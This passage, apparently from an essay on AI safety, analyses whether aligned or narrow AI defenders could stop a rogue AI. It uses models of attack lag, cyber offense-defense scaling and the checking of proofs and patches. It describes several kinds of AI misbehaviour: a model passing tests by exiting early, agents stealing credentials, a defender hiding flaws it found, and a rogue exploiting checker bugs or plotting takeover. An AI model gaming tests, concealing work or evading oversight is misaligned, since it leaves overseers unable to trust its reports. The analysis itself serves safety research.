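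The strong assumption is that the AIs will find it worthwhile to keep people inside the law. In the 1,000-unit world, where courts and police run largely on AI, one unit might seize a factory that belongs to a person. Self-interested units will act against it if they fear being next. But a simple rule that AIs may not steal from AIs would protect every unit, and they lose nothing by leaving people out of it. Humans and AIs are easy to tell apart, so the units could agree on this rule without much discussion. Hanson's "same law" is stable only if something stops them from excluding people this way.

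People could stop AI systems from stealing from them by remaining useful or dangerous enough, though both advantages will probably shrink as AIs improve. Some systems might also care a little about people, or dislike theft whoever the victim is. If enough of them did, a thief could not rely on the others to ignore the theft, and the rule protecting people might survive even after it stopped benefiting the AI systems. But someone would have to have given the systems those motives, so the argument again depends on partial alignment.

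The case for rights and trade is better during the limited period when AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but still have good reasons to deal with people. Salib and Goldstein say that granting rights in this period will, at worst, delay a conflict that was coming anyway. They also recognise that the delay can backfire, because an AI might use its earnings to grow from moderate to overwhelming power, and people would then lose a war they might have won earlier. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what people can build before it ends.

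## Defenders built for narrow tasks whose results can be checked

While AIs still have good reasons to deal with people, people could build defences that work whatever the AIs' goals are. Much of a defence against a rogue AI would consist of products such as software patches, mathematical proofs and vaccines, which people can test without knowing the goals of the AI that made them. A patch that closes a security hole still closes it if the AI that wrote the patch is hostile to its owner.

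This reply to the circularity charge relies on checking the defenders' work, so people don't have to trust the defenders themselves. In the 1,000-unit world, neutral units of unknown loyalty could do defensive jobs as long as somebody checked the results. Nobody would have to predict which of the 990 would take humanity's side in a crisis. How much this helps depends on how much of the defence people can check.

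### Drexler's services

The idea comes mainly from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, whereas writers on superintelligence had mostly pictured a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself. A translation system, for example, takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. It may know a great deal of chemistry and history, because that improves its translations, but Drexler sees no reason why such knowledge should make it behave strategically. Building new services is itself a service, so AI could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself. Developers could make a stable product for one purpose and test it at length before anyone relied on it.

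Drexler applies the same thinking to security. AI systems would design attacks and defences against each other in simulations that favour the attackers. People would then deploy the defences, with ample resources, before any hostile superintelligence could oppose them. He writes that this "does not presuppose a solution to AGI alignment" (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). If he is right, this version of the argument is not circular.

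The plan depends on the defences arriving before the dangerous agents, but he argues only that they could. Capable agents had arrived by 2026, and the Hugging Face attack showed that the systems around them were not ready.

### What makes a result checkable

Checking an answer has to take less effort than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, and it doesn't matter who suggested the numbers.

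An error also has to be detectable before it does harm. Software allows this because testers can run a copy on an isolated machine. *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written security patches, describes how testers run a known attack to confirm that the flaw exists, apply the patch and run the attack again. They then run the program's ordinary tests to see whether the patch broke anything else.

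The last condition is that the result can't hide a second effect. In 2024, a trusted contributor using the name Jia Tan tried to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) cites the episode as a challenge to the old premise that all contributors mean well. The tool still compressed files correctly, so tests of its ordinary function didn't reveal the backdoor. An engineer found it while looking into slow logins.

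### A compression program with a proof

A machine-checked proof comes closest to meeting all three conditions. People can write both programs and mathematical proofs in the programming language Lean, and a computer checks the proofs. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a compression library used in many other programs. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, describes the steps.

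1. Claude wrote a readable version of zlib in Lean.
2. The new version passed the original library's test suite.
3. Claude proved theorems about the new code.
4. It began writing a faster version, which it would have to prove equivalent to the readable one.

The main theorem covers every input d of less than 2<sup>30</sup> bytes, about a gigabyte, and every compression level L:

decompress(compress(d, L)) = d.

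Nobody could establish this by testing, since there are about 10<sup>241</sup> possible inputs of just 100 bytes. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the project took some 660 Claude sessions over two months. Checking the proof takes much less work. A person reads the few lines of the theorem, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof. If Claude had included a false step, by mistake or on purpose, the kernel should have rejected it.

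*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a test in which another Claude agent attacked the code, with the theorems removed so that it wouldn't know about the proof. In about 105 million automated trials with malformed inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code. It did find two bugs outside the part the proofs covered.

One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes of data, and the program would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the software every Lean program depends on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. The largest n the machine can represent is 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, and adding 24 to that wraps the result around to 23. The runtime would then reserve 23 bytes and copy far more data into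 them, a well-known kind of flaw that attackers exploit.

The main theorem also guarantees less than it seems to. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. So would a decompressor with a backdoor triggered only by an input that the compressor never produces. Other theorems and the test suite can rule out some of these tricks, but somebody has to think of them first. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and requiring a proof that the fast one always gives the same output. This would catch both tricks, but not a fast program that leaks a secret key through tiny differences in its running time, unless the specification also covered time.

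de Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", but a checker can be. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean appear to accept a tiny bogus proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Anthropic had recently announced a genuine proof of the same theorem, 13 million lines long. Nobody is going to read that, so confidence in it depends on the statement of the theorem and on the checker. A hostile AI would have every reason to look for bugs of this kind. One safeguard is to run a proof through several kernels by different programmers, and Lean (2026) lists three besides the original. They help against a bug in one kernel, though not against a mistake they all share.

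### Sorting the defender's work

| Task | How checkable | How people check it | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a program | Easy | A small program verifies each step | Properties nobody stated |
| Patch with tests | Easy | Repeat the attack, then run ordinary tests | A variant of the attack, or a subtle change in behaviour |
| Vaccine candidate | Partly | Laboratory work, then trials | Rare or delayed harm |
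| Intrusion alert | Partly | Investigate the system it points to | Intrusions that set off no alert |
| Strategic advice | Hard | Follow it and wait | Bad advice that sounded reasonable |
| Deciding who is hostile | Hard | Weigh evidence, some of it possibly forged | A false accusation |
| Striking back | Hard | Rehearse in simulation | Damage nobody can undo |

Vaccines are in the middle because they can be checked, but only slowly and incompletely. Suppose 30,000 people receive a candidate and none suffers a particular injury. By the 3/n rule used earlier for test failures, the injury rate is probably below one in 10,000. If a billion people then take the vaccine, up to 100,000 could still be injured. Regulators accept this uncertainty from human companies partly because those companies don't want to hurt their customers. A rogue AI might aim for harms too rare or too slow for the trial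 to detect.

Strategic advice fails all three conditions. An adviser's plan for a ten-year conflict may be as hard to judge as to write, its faults appear only after people have followed it, and it can serve the adviser's interests as well as theirs. Drexler hopes that AI advisers will offer options with estimated costs and risks and leave the choice to people. He also recognises that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing rather than good. (Research on how to align the next AI is harder to place in the table, and some people's hopes depend on its being checkable.)

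### The AI Cyber Challenge

Patches have the most evidence behind them of any part of this work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Systems scored points for an input that triggered a flaw and more points for a patch.

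DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. The average patch took 45 minutes, and the average task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for such flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25 real flaws found and 12 patched.

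That is impressive for the price, but Zhang and colleagues also tested whether patches that pass automatic checks are correct. For each of the 63 flaws, they gave two simple patching agents an input that triggered it. Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. One agent, Claude Code, wrote patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but two people who reviewed them by hand rejected 20 (38%). They rejected 26 of the other agent's 57 passing patches (46%). Often an agent had stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by putting a fixed limit on an infinite loop. One patch to an image library gave wrong colours at the edges.

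The two agents' model use cost about $341 altogether, while the manual review took two person-weeks. Checking the patches thoroughly was therefore much more expensive than making them, so calling a patch with tests "easy to check" overstates the case. Other studies also found that code can pass its tests and still be faulty. In *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), 10.3% of AI-written security patches passed all the functional tests but left the program open to attack. For flaws in permissions, which control who may do what, the share was 35%. According to *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), one model in training learned to pass its tests by making the program exit with a success code before the tests could run.

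The share of correct patches also varied widely among the finalists, from 23% to 100%. The team with 100% attacked each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. The organisers also scored every patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams. This is a good use of many rival AIs, since a rival doesn't need to be loyal to anyone to help test a patch by trying hard to break it.

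The competition also tested how well teams judged security alerts, by sending them 13 warnings about the code, eight valid and five false. Two teams that relied mainly on an AI's judgement got ten and nine right. Calling every warning valid would have scored eight. Two other teams mostly waited for an input that proved the flaw was real. They made no mistakes, but one answered only seven warnings and the other only one. These warnings were about faulty code rather than break-ins in progress, but an investigator with a doubtful intrusion alert faces a similar choice between guessing and waiting for proof.

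All these systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably write better patches. They may also write better-looking wrong ones.

### Giving defenders strong models first

The teams and DARPA agreed to publish all seven systems, which helps both the maintainers of open-source software and anyone who wants to attack it. The alternative is defender-first access, in which a developer withholds a strong model from the public while maintainers of important software use it to find and fix flaws. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model because of its skill at finding vulnerabilities, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, whose author was sceptical of the reason. Withholding a model helps defenders only if they have access to it and enough time to use it before attackers get something similar.

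Suppose a new model can expose 100 flaws in widely used software. If defenders patch 68% of them, as in the DARPA final, and users install 80% of the patches before attackers get an equivalent model, about 54 flaws are closed and 46 are still open. Attackers can also study a published patch to learn where to look on machines that haven't been updated. If every user installed the patches in time, another 14 flaws would be closed without any improvement in the AI.

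In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann point out that engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. Companies rarely use them because they have built a multi-trillion-dollar industry on insecure foundations. Peterson and colleagues expect that, after a major attack, frightened organisations would spend even more on familiar methods that don't work. They favour growing secure systems alongside the old ones until people can switch, much as building codes require owners to reinforce old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate.

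### General models doing narrow jobs

Drexler imagined specialised products, but today's narrow services mostly run on general models. The team that came third in the DARPA final relied mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*, and its leader said the system would still function without its non-AI parts. Claude wrote the zlib proofs without special training in theorem proving.

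This matters because checking covers only the finished product, and a general agent can do much else while producing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a narrow task with a checkable result, but checking their answers would not have revealed that they were stealing credentials elsewhere. An agent could copy a company's passwords while writing a perfect patch, and the patch would still pass every test described above.

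Drexler proposes that developers who already have opaque systems they don't trust should keep them away from real problems and have them compete to build a "learning kernel" (unrelated to Lean's kernel), a very compact program that can learn many different skills from training data. The competition rewards short programs, so the winner should leave out any knowledge of geography, history or people that doesn't help with learning. Developers could then train it for one job at a time. Nobody has shown that this works for anything as broad as security. Developers have also had commercial reasons to build models with wide knowledge instead, since one such model is useful for thousands of jobs.

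### Work that an AI leaves undone

People can check the flaws an AI reports, but they can't easily tell whether it has withheld others. The DARPA organisers could tell how many planted flaws went unreported because they knew there were 63. In ordinary software nobody knows the total, so a system that reports 40 flaws may have found 60. A system might also say that it couldn't prove a theorem when it hadn't tried very hard.

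Owners can use two systems to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one finds 50 flaws and the other finds 40, with 25 on both lists. If they search independently, the second system's results suggest that the first finds 25 out of every 40 flaws, so the total is about 50 × 40 / 25 = 80. Together they have found 65, so about 15 remain. But if both systems are copies of one model and both hide the same 20 flaws, the estimate is still 80 when the true total is 100.

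Planting extra flaws, as DARPA did, would reveal a lazy or incompetent defender, but not one that could tell planted flaws from real ones and held back only the real ones. The rogue needs just one usable flaw, so a defender that did 99% of its work honestly could still do decisive harm in the other 1%. When an omission matters as much as a mistake, people still need some reason to think the defender is trying, which might be loyalty, a reward for each flaw it reports, or competition from systems with different makers.

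### The part of the defence nobody can check

A rogue AI can choose where to attack. Suppose it has four independent routes to a takeover, and defences stop it on each with probability 0.95. All four defences hold with probability 0.81. If one route is unchecked and its defence holds with probability only 0.3, the probability that all four hold falls to 0.26. Making the other three defences perfect would raise it only to 0.3.

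Verified software does little to block attacks that rely on persuasion. In AISI's worst case, the agent's goal was to get a maintainer to change a program, so a proof about the original version would not have stopped it.

Drexler's security plan also includes tasks from the hard end of the table, namely surveillance and physical measures against threats. To make them easier, he would have security services estimate the most that an untrusted group could physically do and keep that below a dangerous level, whatever the group's intentions. Equipment is easier to check than intentions, but inspectors need access to count it, and somebody has to act if there is too much. He expects people to keep control of strategy, where quality matters more than speed, but accepts that speed will often favour AI control of tactical decisions. In a fast conflict, then, people could approve and rehearse the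 rules of engagement beforehand, but an AI would apply them. If the rogue created a situation that the rehearsals hadn't covered, nobody could check the AI's decision before it acted.

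## Whether defenders must be as capable as the rogue

An AI that has to act in a fast conflict, with nobody checking its decisions, needs to make good ones. Pessimists about the balance of power think it needs to be about as good at this as the rogue AI it is fighting, and they base a version of the circularity charge on this claim.

If a rogue AI is far more capable than people, it will think of attacks that a much weaker defender would never anticipate, so only a defender at least nearly as capable as the rogue can stop it. But that defender would be about as hard to align as the rogue was, and the rogue exists because somebody failed to align it. Anyone who can build a trustworthy defender that capable has already solved alignment, which the defender was supposed to make less urgent.

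The argument fails if weaker systems can defend against a rogue, because people could then rely on older models, which they have had longer to test and which are less able to deceive them. Much therefore depends on how large a gap in ability defenders can make up by other means.

### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The race that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe, in which the first capable AI tries to disable its rivals, comes from an explicit model of how far behind a defender can afford to be. The Lag-Attack-Defence model has two AIs, both of which seek power, and it measures everything in time. AI's *takeoff* begins when it comes into existence and ends when it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. The model has four quantities:

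- TT, the time that takeoff lasts, which is the same for both AIs
- LT, the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's
- AT, the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival
- DT, the time the follower needs to make itself safe

The leader can strike at time TT + AT, and the follower is safe at time LT + TT + DT. TT cancels out, so the leader ends up alone whenever

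AT < LT + DT.

To avoid losing, a follower must be able to defend in less time than the leader needs to attack, and the difference must be greater than the time by which the follower lags behind.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat them as normally distributed. In their safer example, the lag averages 15 units, attack 30 and defence 3, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. LT + DT − AT then averages −12, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if this quantity is above zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above its average, so the leader's probability of winning is about 0.003. In their other example, the lag averages 60 units, attack 6 and defence 3. LT + DT − AT then averages 57, with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the leader is practically certain to win.

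The follower does well in the safer example mainly because an attack takes ten times as long as a defence. Better AI could remove this advantage even if it speeds up attack and defence equally. If it halves both times, to 15 and 1.5, while the lag stays at 15 and the spreads don't change, the average moves from −12 to +1.5 and the leader's chance of winning rises from 0.3% to about 63%. An equal speedup helps whoever is ahead, unless the lag shrinks too.

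People who can't guess at distributions can use a cruder method. The leader always wins if the lag alone is longer than the attack time, or if defence takes longer than attack. Somebody who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might reasonably put the probability that at least one of these conditions holds at 92%. This is a lower bound on the leader's chance of winning, since the leader also wins some of the remaining cases.

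Pessimists care a great deal about an AI's superior ability, but in the model it matters only if it changes one of the times. Once the follower has completed its defence, it is safe from any attacker, however capable. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say they took this idea from cybersecurity, and they suggest replacing it with a probability of success that depends on each side's resources. They also discuss an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which ability matters more. A project with a six-month lead takes nine months to go from human level to a point where progress accelerates, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. It therefore reaches superintelligence three months before its rival's progress accelerates. In the basic model, this burst of progress doesn't affect who survives.

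In this model, a multipolar outcome means only that the follower has protected itself. The model assumes that both AIs want power, so the follower has no reason to extend its defences to people. People have some hope only under the separate assumption that a fraction of the surviving AIs are aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also don't think the model describes a war between AIs and humans very well, because there is no natural way to define a lag for humans. They expect such a conflict to look more like a conventional war, and Goldstein uses a bargaining model for it instead.

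### What deters a leader from attacking

A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. Like a system deciding whether to join a plot, it has to compare victory and failure with its present situation. If it values victory at 100, peace at 50 and a failed attack at 0, it needs a better than even chance of winning. If failure leaves it no worse off than peace, any chance of winning is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that attackers will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

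More rivals make an attack less attractive, since the leader has to defeat all of them to end up alone. If it has an independent 90% chance against each, it has a 59% chance of defeating all five of five rivals and a 35% chance of defeating all ten of ten. With the values above, it would attack five rivals but not ten. It would also have to divide its resources among the attacks, so each would take longer.

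Uncertainty also helps. An AI that doesn't know whether it is the leader has to consider that another may strike first, and an undefended system would lose everything if attacked, so it has more reason to spend its effort on defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it may be easier to influence what AIs believe and value than to change how long attacks take. But they also warn that more AI projects would make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking systems, and harder to detect and disable any that are built anyway.

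No follower has to be as capable as the leader for this to work, but the leader has to care about failure and estimate the odds of failure sensibly. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months may have little to lose.

### How the alignment tax lengthens the lag

The basic model assumes that takeoff takes the same amount of time for every AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention the alignment tax as a reason to doubt this, because the extra constraints on an aligned system may make it slightly less capable. If the follower is aligned and its takeoff takes longer, TT no longer cancels, and the difference adds to the lag. For example, if the leader's takeoff lasts 100 units of time and the aligned follower's lasts 10% longer, the follower is effectively ten units further behind.

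Applied to their safer example, with everything else unchanged, the tax has these effects:

| Delay caused by the tax | Effective lag | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 25 | 32% |
| 15 | 30 | 75% |

The follower starts with a margin of 12 units. A tax that uses up a small part of it does little harm, but the danger grows quickly once the margin is nearly gone.

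People disagree about whether the alignment tax exists. One commenter on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argued that misaligned AI is easier to build than aligned AI, and that companies making aligned systems will lose some speed and performance, so the most powerful systems at any given time would be misaligned. Barak doubted this because he expects alignment to be crucial to making AI useful, which gives developers commercial reasons to spend more on it. The commenter replied that a scheming AI would also be very useful, or at least seem so, until it was too late. A system that behaves well for strategic reasons gives its owner the benefits of alignment in ordinary work without its developer having to align it.

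Barak is probably right about visible faults, since customers won't pay for an agent that ignores instructions. Developers have much less commercial reason to remove faults that appear only when a takeover is possible.

Defenders can also fall behind for reasons unrelated to training. The lag that matters is between the strongest AI that might go rogue and the strongest AI that defenders can use, which a ranking of public models doesn't measure. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could not have bought it. The cyber-misuse filters on public models may also hinder defenders who need to study an attack.

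### Why a weaker defender might still win

Defenders would have several advantages that a ranking by ability leaves out. They start with most of the world's computers, money and people. They can prepare defenses in advance and work openly, while the rogue has to hide and acquire whatever it needs. They can also ask banks, governments and cloud companies for help.

Barak thinks early warning is a large advantage. In what he calls the "refusal game", an attacker seeking forbidden information from an AI needs to get an answer only once, but in the "detection game", the attacker has to avoid notice on every query. He also observes that the victims of several famous attacks, including Pearl Harbor and 9/11, would have benefited from both better information and better reasoning. The attackers would often have done better to calculate more carefully too, because they would have seen that the attack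 wouldn't get them what they wanted.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, commented on the same essay that "winning a war against a rogue AI seems potentially doable", even if the AI is substantially more capable than humans. He added that the defenders' chances depend heavily on which AIs they can effectively use, since the ones they have might be misaligned. On this view, defenders may not need to match the rogue's capabilities, but they still need some AI they can trust. Another comment in the discussion suggested that if AI took six months to go from the level of the mathematician John von Neumann to superintelligence, that could still be enough time to win a war.

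Greenblatt also guesses that defence isn't at a great disadvantage even at the limit of what technology allows. But the defences could be very unpleasant. People might have to live inside laboratories of the highest biosafety level, or exist as computer emulations. An attacker might even be able to destroy any fixed location, which would make living on a planet too dangerous. He notes that people could avoid all this by not letting a rogue superintelligence exist for long. So the advantages of weaker defenders matter most early on, when the rogue still has little equipment and few places to run.

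How much these advantages count for also differs a good deal between computer systems, biology and physical force.

### Cyber defence

The usual view is that cyberattackers have an easier job than defenders. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attributes this to defenders having to secure vast systems while attackers need to succeed only once. AI has traditionally helped defenders by letting them do more work. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages on both sides. Attackers choose the target, time and goal, while defenders need reliable systems and have more bureaucracy. But attacks take time, attackers lack legitimacy, and defenders outnumber them.

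Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens to this balance as both sides invest more. Their simplest cyber model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the defender doesn't know about. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, each searching at random and independently. The number the attacker can use is

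A × (N − D) / N,

where neither A nor D can exceed N. Suppose there are 100 flaws. If each side finds ten, the attacker has nine usable ones, because the two are unlikely to have found the same flaws. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the number is back to nine, and at 100 it is zero. Growing investment therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *OD-scaling*, for offensive-then-defensive.

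In this model, a defender that finds all 100 flaws is safe from this kind of attack whether the attacker is its equal or a thousand times stronger. A weaker defender with more computing time might be able to find them all, so defenders may not need to be as capable as the attacker.

Results from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge allow a rough guess at where defenders are on the curve. In a year, the share of flaws found rose from 37% to 86%, and the share patched rose from 25% to 68%. Suppose an attacker had the same tools and searched independently. Per 100 flaws, it would have found about 28 unpatched ones in the first year (37 × 0.75) and about 28 in the second (86 × 0.32). So a year of very fast progress would have left the attacker with almost the same number of usable flaws, with the two results on opposite sides of the curve's peak. Further progress on both sides would start to favour the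 defenders.

The calculation is crude, partly because two AIs with similar tools may find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that such overlap favours the defender. If the attacker found exactly the flaws that the defenders did, it could use only those the defenders had not patched, which is 12 per 100 in the semifinal and 18 in the final. Both numbers are lower than in the original calculation, but the attacker now gains from progress, because finding flaws improved more than patching them.

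The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that both sides can recognise the same ones. The second assumption could fail if the rogue is far more capable than the defenders. Suppose the defenders can recognise 100 flaws, and the rogue can recognise these and 20 more. Those 20 stay open however much computing time the defenders use. This seems to be the pessimists' strongest argument. Machine-checked proofs might close part of the gap, because a proof that a program has no flaws of a certain type also covers flaws that no defender would have recognised.

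Layers of defence illustrate the same difference between quantity and ability. Suppose an intruder has to pass six independent layers, each of which lets through one attempt in ten. One attempt in a million gets through all six. An attacker who makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, but two more layers reduce this to 1%. A cleverer attacker who passes each layer half the time gets through six layers once in 64 attempts, and the defenders would need 20 layers to bring this back to one in a million.

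Finding and fixing flaws also takes up only part of the time that defence needs. Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that data hasn't changed. Researchers knew of weaknesses in it in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it as late as 2020. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis to "trailing-edge" organisations, which may face attackers with AI while their own defences still move at human speed. A leading company might have passed the top of the curve while a small hospital is still on the way up, and the rogue can choose to attack the hospital.

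### Biological defence

Pessimists have a more frightening example in biology than in software. Greenblatt asked Barak about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. He guessed that about 50 experts intent on maximum damage could in principle build such bacteria if nobody stopped the project, and thought the result would most likely kill a majority of people, with a substantial chance of killing over 95%. Another commenter thought the bacteria would be too hard to make, and that people could ultimately counter them. Greenblatt acknowledged that American intelligence agencies might fairly easily stop such a project if they tried.

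Barak replied that people would have a good chance if the intelligence of 5,000 experts were preparing against the intelligence of 50. According to the next reply, it might take more than 5,000 experts to keep deaths below 30%, because the bacteria could also kill most large plants, and antibiotics for people would not protect the plants. Staying indoors, as people did during COVID-19, would not help much either. Barak said that he wasn't an expert on biology and couldn't really argue about such scenarios, and nobody in the exchange offered experimental evidence.

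In the 1,000-unit world, if it takes 100 defending units to offset each hostile one, ten hostile units would require 1,000 defenders. Only 990 are left, so they wouldn't be enough even if all of them were loyal. In a biological attack, matching the rogue's capability wouldn't help much either, because a defender as clever as the rogue would still have to manufacture a treatment and distribute it to billions of people while the disease spread. Much of biological defence is work that people can do beforehand without superhuman help, such as improving air filtration and controlling who can order dangerous materials.

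Barak also expects an attack to get much harder as it approaches extinction, so that killing 99% of people might take ten times the effort of killing 90%. His critic thought the factor was more like two, and added that a rogue might not need to kill everyone. If a rogue controls 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of its opponents' resources, they are left with about 0.05% of the original total. The rogue then has twice as much as they do and may be able to outgrow them.

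### Physical defence

A rogue AI starts without an army, so the defenders' head start is largest here. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion suggests that head start could make up for much of the defenders' inferiority in capability. In the model, a border has ten points where an attacker might break through. At most one unit of force fits at any point, and attackers need twice the defenders' numbers to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can.

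If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to a point defended by a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units break through. With two or three units each, 1.2 break through, with four each, 0.8 do, and with five each, none do. Five defending units would also stop ten attacking units, or a hundred, because only one can fight at each point and half a defending unit is enough to stop it. The defender can be much weaker overall if it covers the whole line. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army went round it.

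Missile defence seems to work differently. If defenders fire one interceptor at each incoming missile and half the interceptors miss, five missiles out of ten get through, and 500 out of 1,000. Larger numbers on both sides keep helping the attacker, because defenders probably can't fill the air with interceptors densely enough to block every path. Drones can hover, coordinate and fight several opponents in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might block every path. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

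These models assume that each side keeps its own weapons. A rogue that broke into the defenders' drones would capture them, so the defenders' physical head start depends on how secure their software is.

### Losing in a single domain

A further objection is that if a rogue can take over by winning in any one domain, defenders have to hold all of them. Good software defences wouldn't make up for a successful biological attack. Another of Barak's critics expects AI to produce about a hundred years of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal technologies. Each would be a separate way to lose, and a 95% chance of surviving each of ten would leave only a 60% chance of surviving them all. The critic points out that people in 1825 could probably have learned to deflect an asteroid eventually, but not in a few years.

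Barak answers that if aligned AIs dominate, they will usually discover a dangerous technology first and have time to prepare. This works only if discovering a weapon early gives enough warning to build the defence. The critic accepted that the ratio of defensive to offensive effort is probably finite for the vast majority of dangerous technologies, but thought optimists needed to quickly make a case for nearly every one of them.

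The objection is less decisive if takeovers require many steps. To carry out a biological attack, a rogue might have to escape from its developer, obtain money, order materials, recruit someone with a laboratory and release the result. If people have a 20% chance of catching it at each of five steps, the rogue succeeds 33% of the time. Raising that chance to 40% cuts its chance of success to 8%. Because the steps span several domains, defenders might catch the rogue through its bank transfers without being cleverer than it at biology.

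So the rogue's chance of success depends heavily on how many steps its shortest route has. If it only had to escape and persuade one person to connect it to a weapon, the defenders would have two chances to stop it. If they had a 20% chance of stopping it at each step, it would succeed 64% of the time. It could also try several routes, but if catching it on one exposes the rest, each additional attempt increases the risk to the rogue.

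### Legal limits on defenders

A rogue AI can copy itself onto hacked computers, spend stolen money and blackmail people. A defender has human owners whom a court can punish, so it generally has to obey the law. In the United States, for example, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally forbids a company from breaking into someone else's computer, even to stop an attack coming from it. If a rogue is running on rented servers, the defender can ask the company that owns them to shut it off. If that company refuses or is based in an unfriendly country, a private defender may have no other lawful way to stop the rogue.

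The law also helps defenders. They can hire people openly, buy computing power, warn the public and get a warrant. A defender belonging to the police or the army would have more freedom than one belonging to a security company, but it would need to answer reliably to its country's political leaders. Governments could relax the rules for defensive AI, but people may not want their computers open to such a system, and legislators would have to act before the emergency.

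The law helps defenders least against a rogue AI that breaks no laws. Such an AI could earn money, rent servers and lobby politicians legally, and the police would have no grounds to stop it until it was strong enough to ignore them. Its owner might even approve. Defenders could still compete with it for customers or give politicians better advice, but their success would depend a good deal on whether they were as capable as the rogue.

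In an emergency, governments have options that don't require a clever defender. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, examines three responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and a specialised AI to fight it. In principle, one government could carry out any of these quickly and alone. It is uncertain whether any of them would work, and all three could do a lot of collateral damage. A pulse or a shutdown would also disable many of the defenders' own systems, so they would lose the advantage in computing power that was supposed to make up for their lower ability.

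Officials would also have to recognise what was happening before they used any of these. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security and what to recommend to the president. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem in 2026, when more than three weeks passed between the first warning about their agents and the discovery that the company's own tests were behind the attack on Hugging Face.

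## What share of AI capacity must be aligned

Weaker defenders can partly compensate with numbers, but people rarely say how many defenders they mean. Proponents of the balance of power tend to say that "most" AI systems will be aligned, while critics tend to assume that nearly all of them would have to be. Simple arithmetic can clarify what each side has to believe, though it can't settle which side is right.

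### Relative power

In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, Barak uses the example of North Korea to argue that what a misaligned agent can do depends on its relative power. He thinks the present world order rests on the same principle, because governments and companies spend far more on armies, police and safety than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. If AI multiplies the efforts of both groups, governments and companies should stay ahead.

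AI may not multiply them equally. Suppose that without AI it takes k<sub>0</sub> units of defence to offset one unit of attack, and that AI makes attackers x times as effective and defenders y times. The defence cost ratio is then

k = k<sub>0</sub> × x / y.

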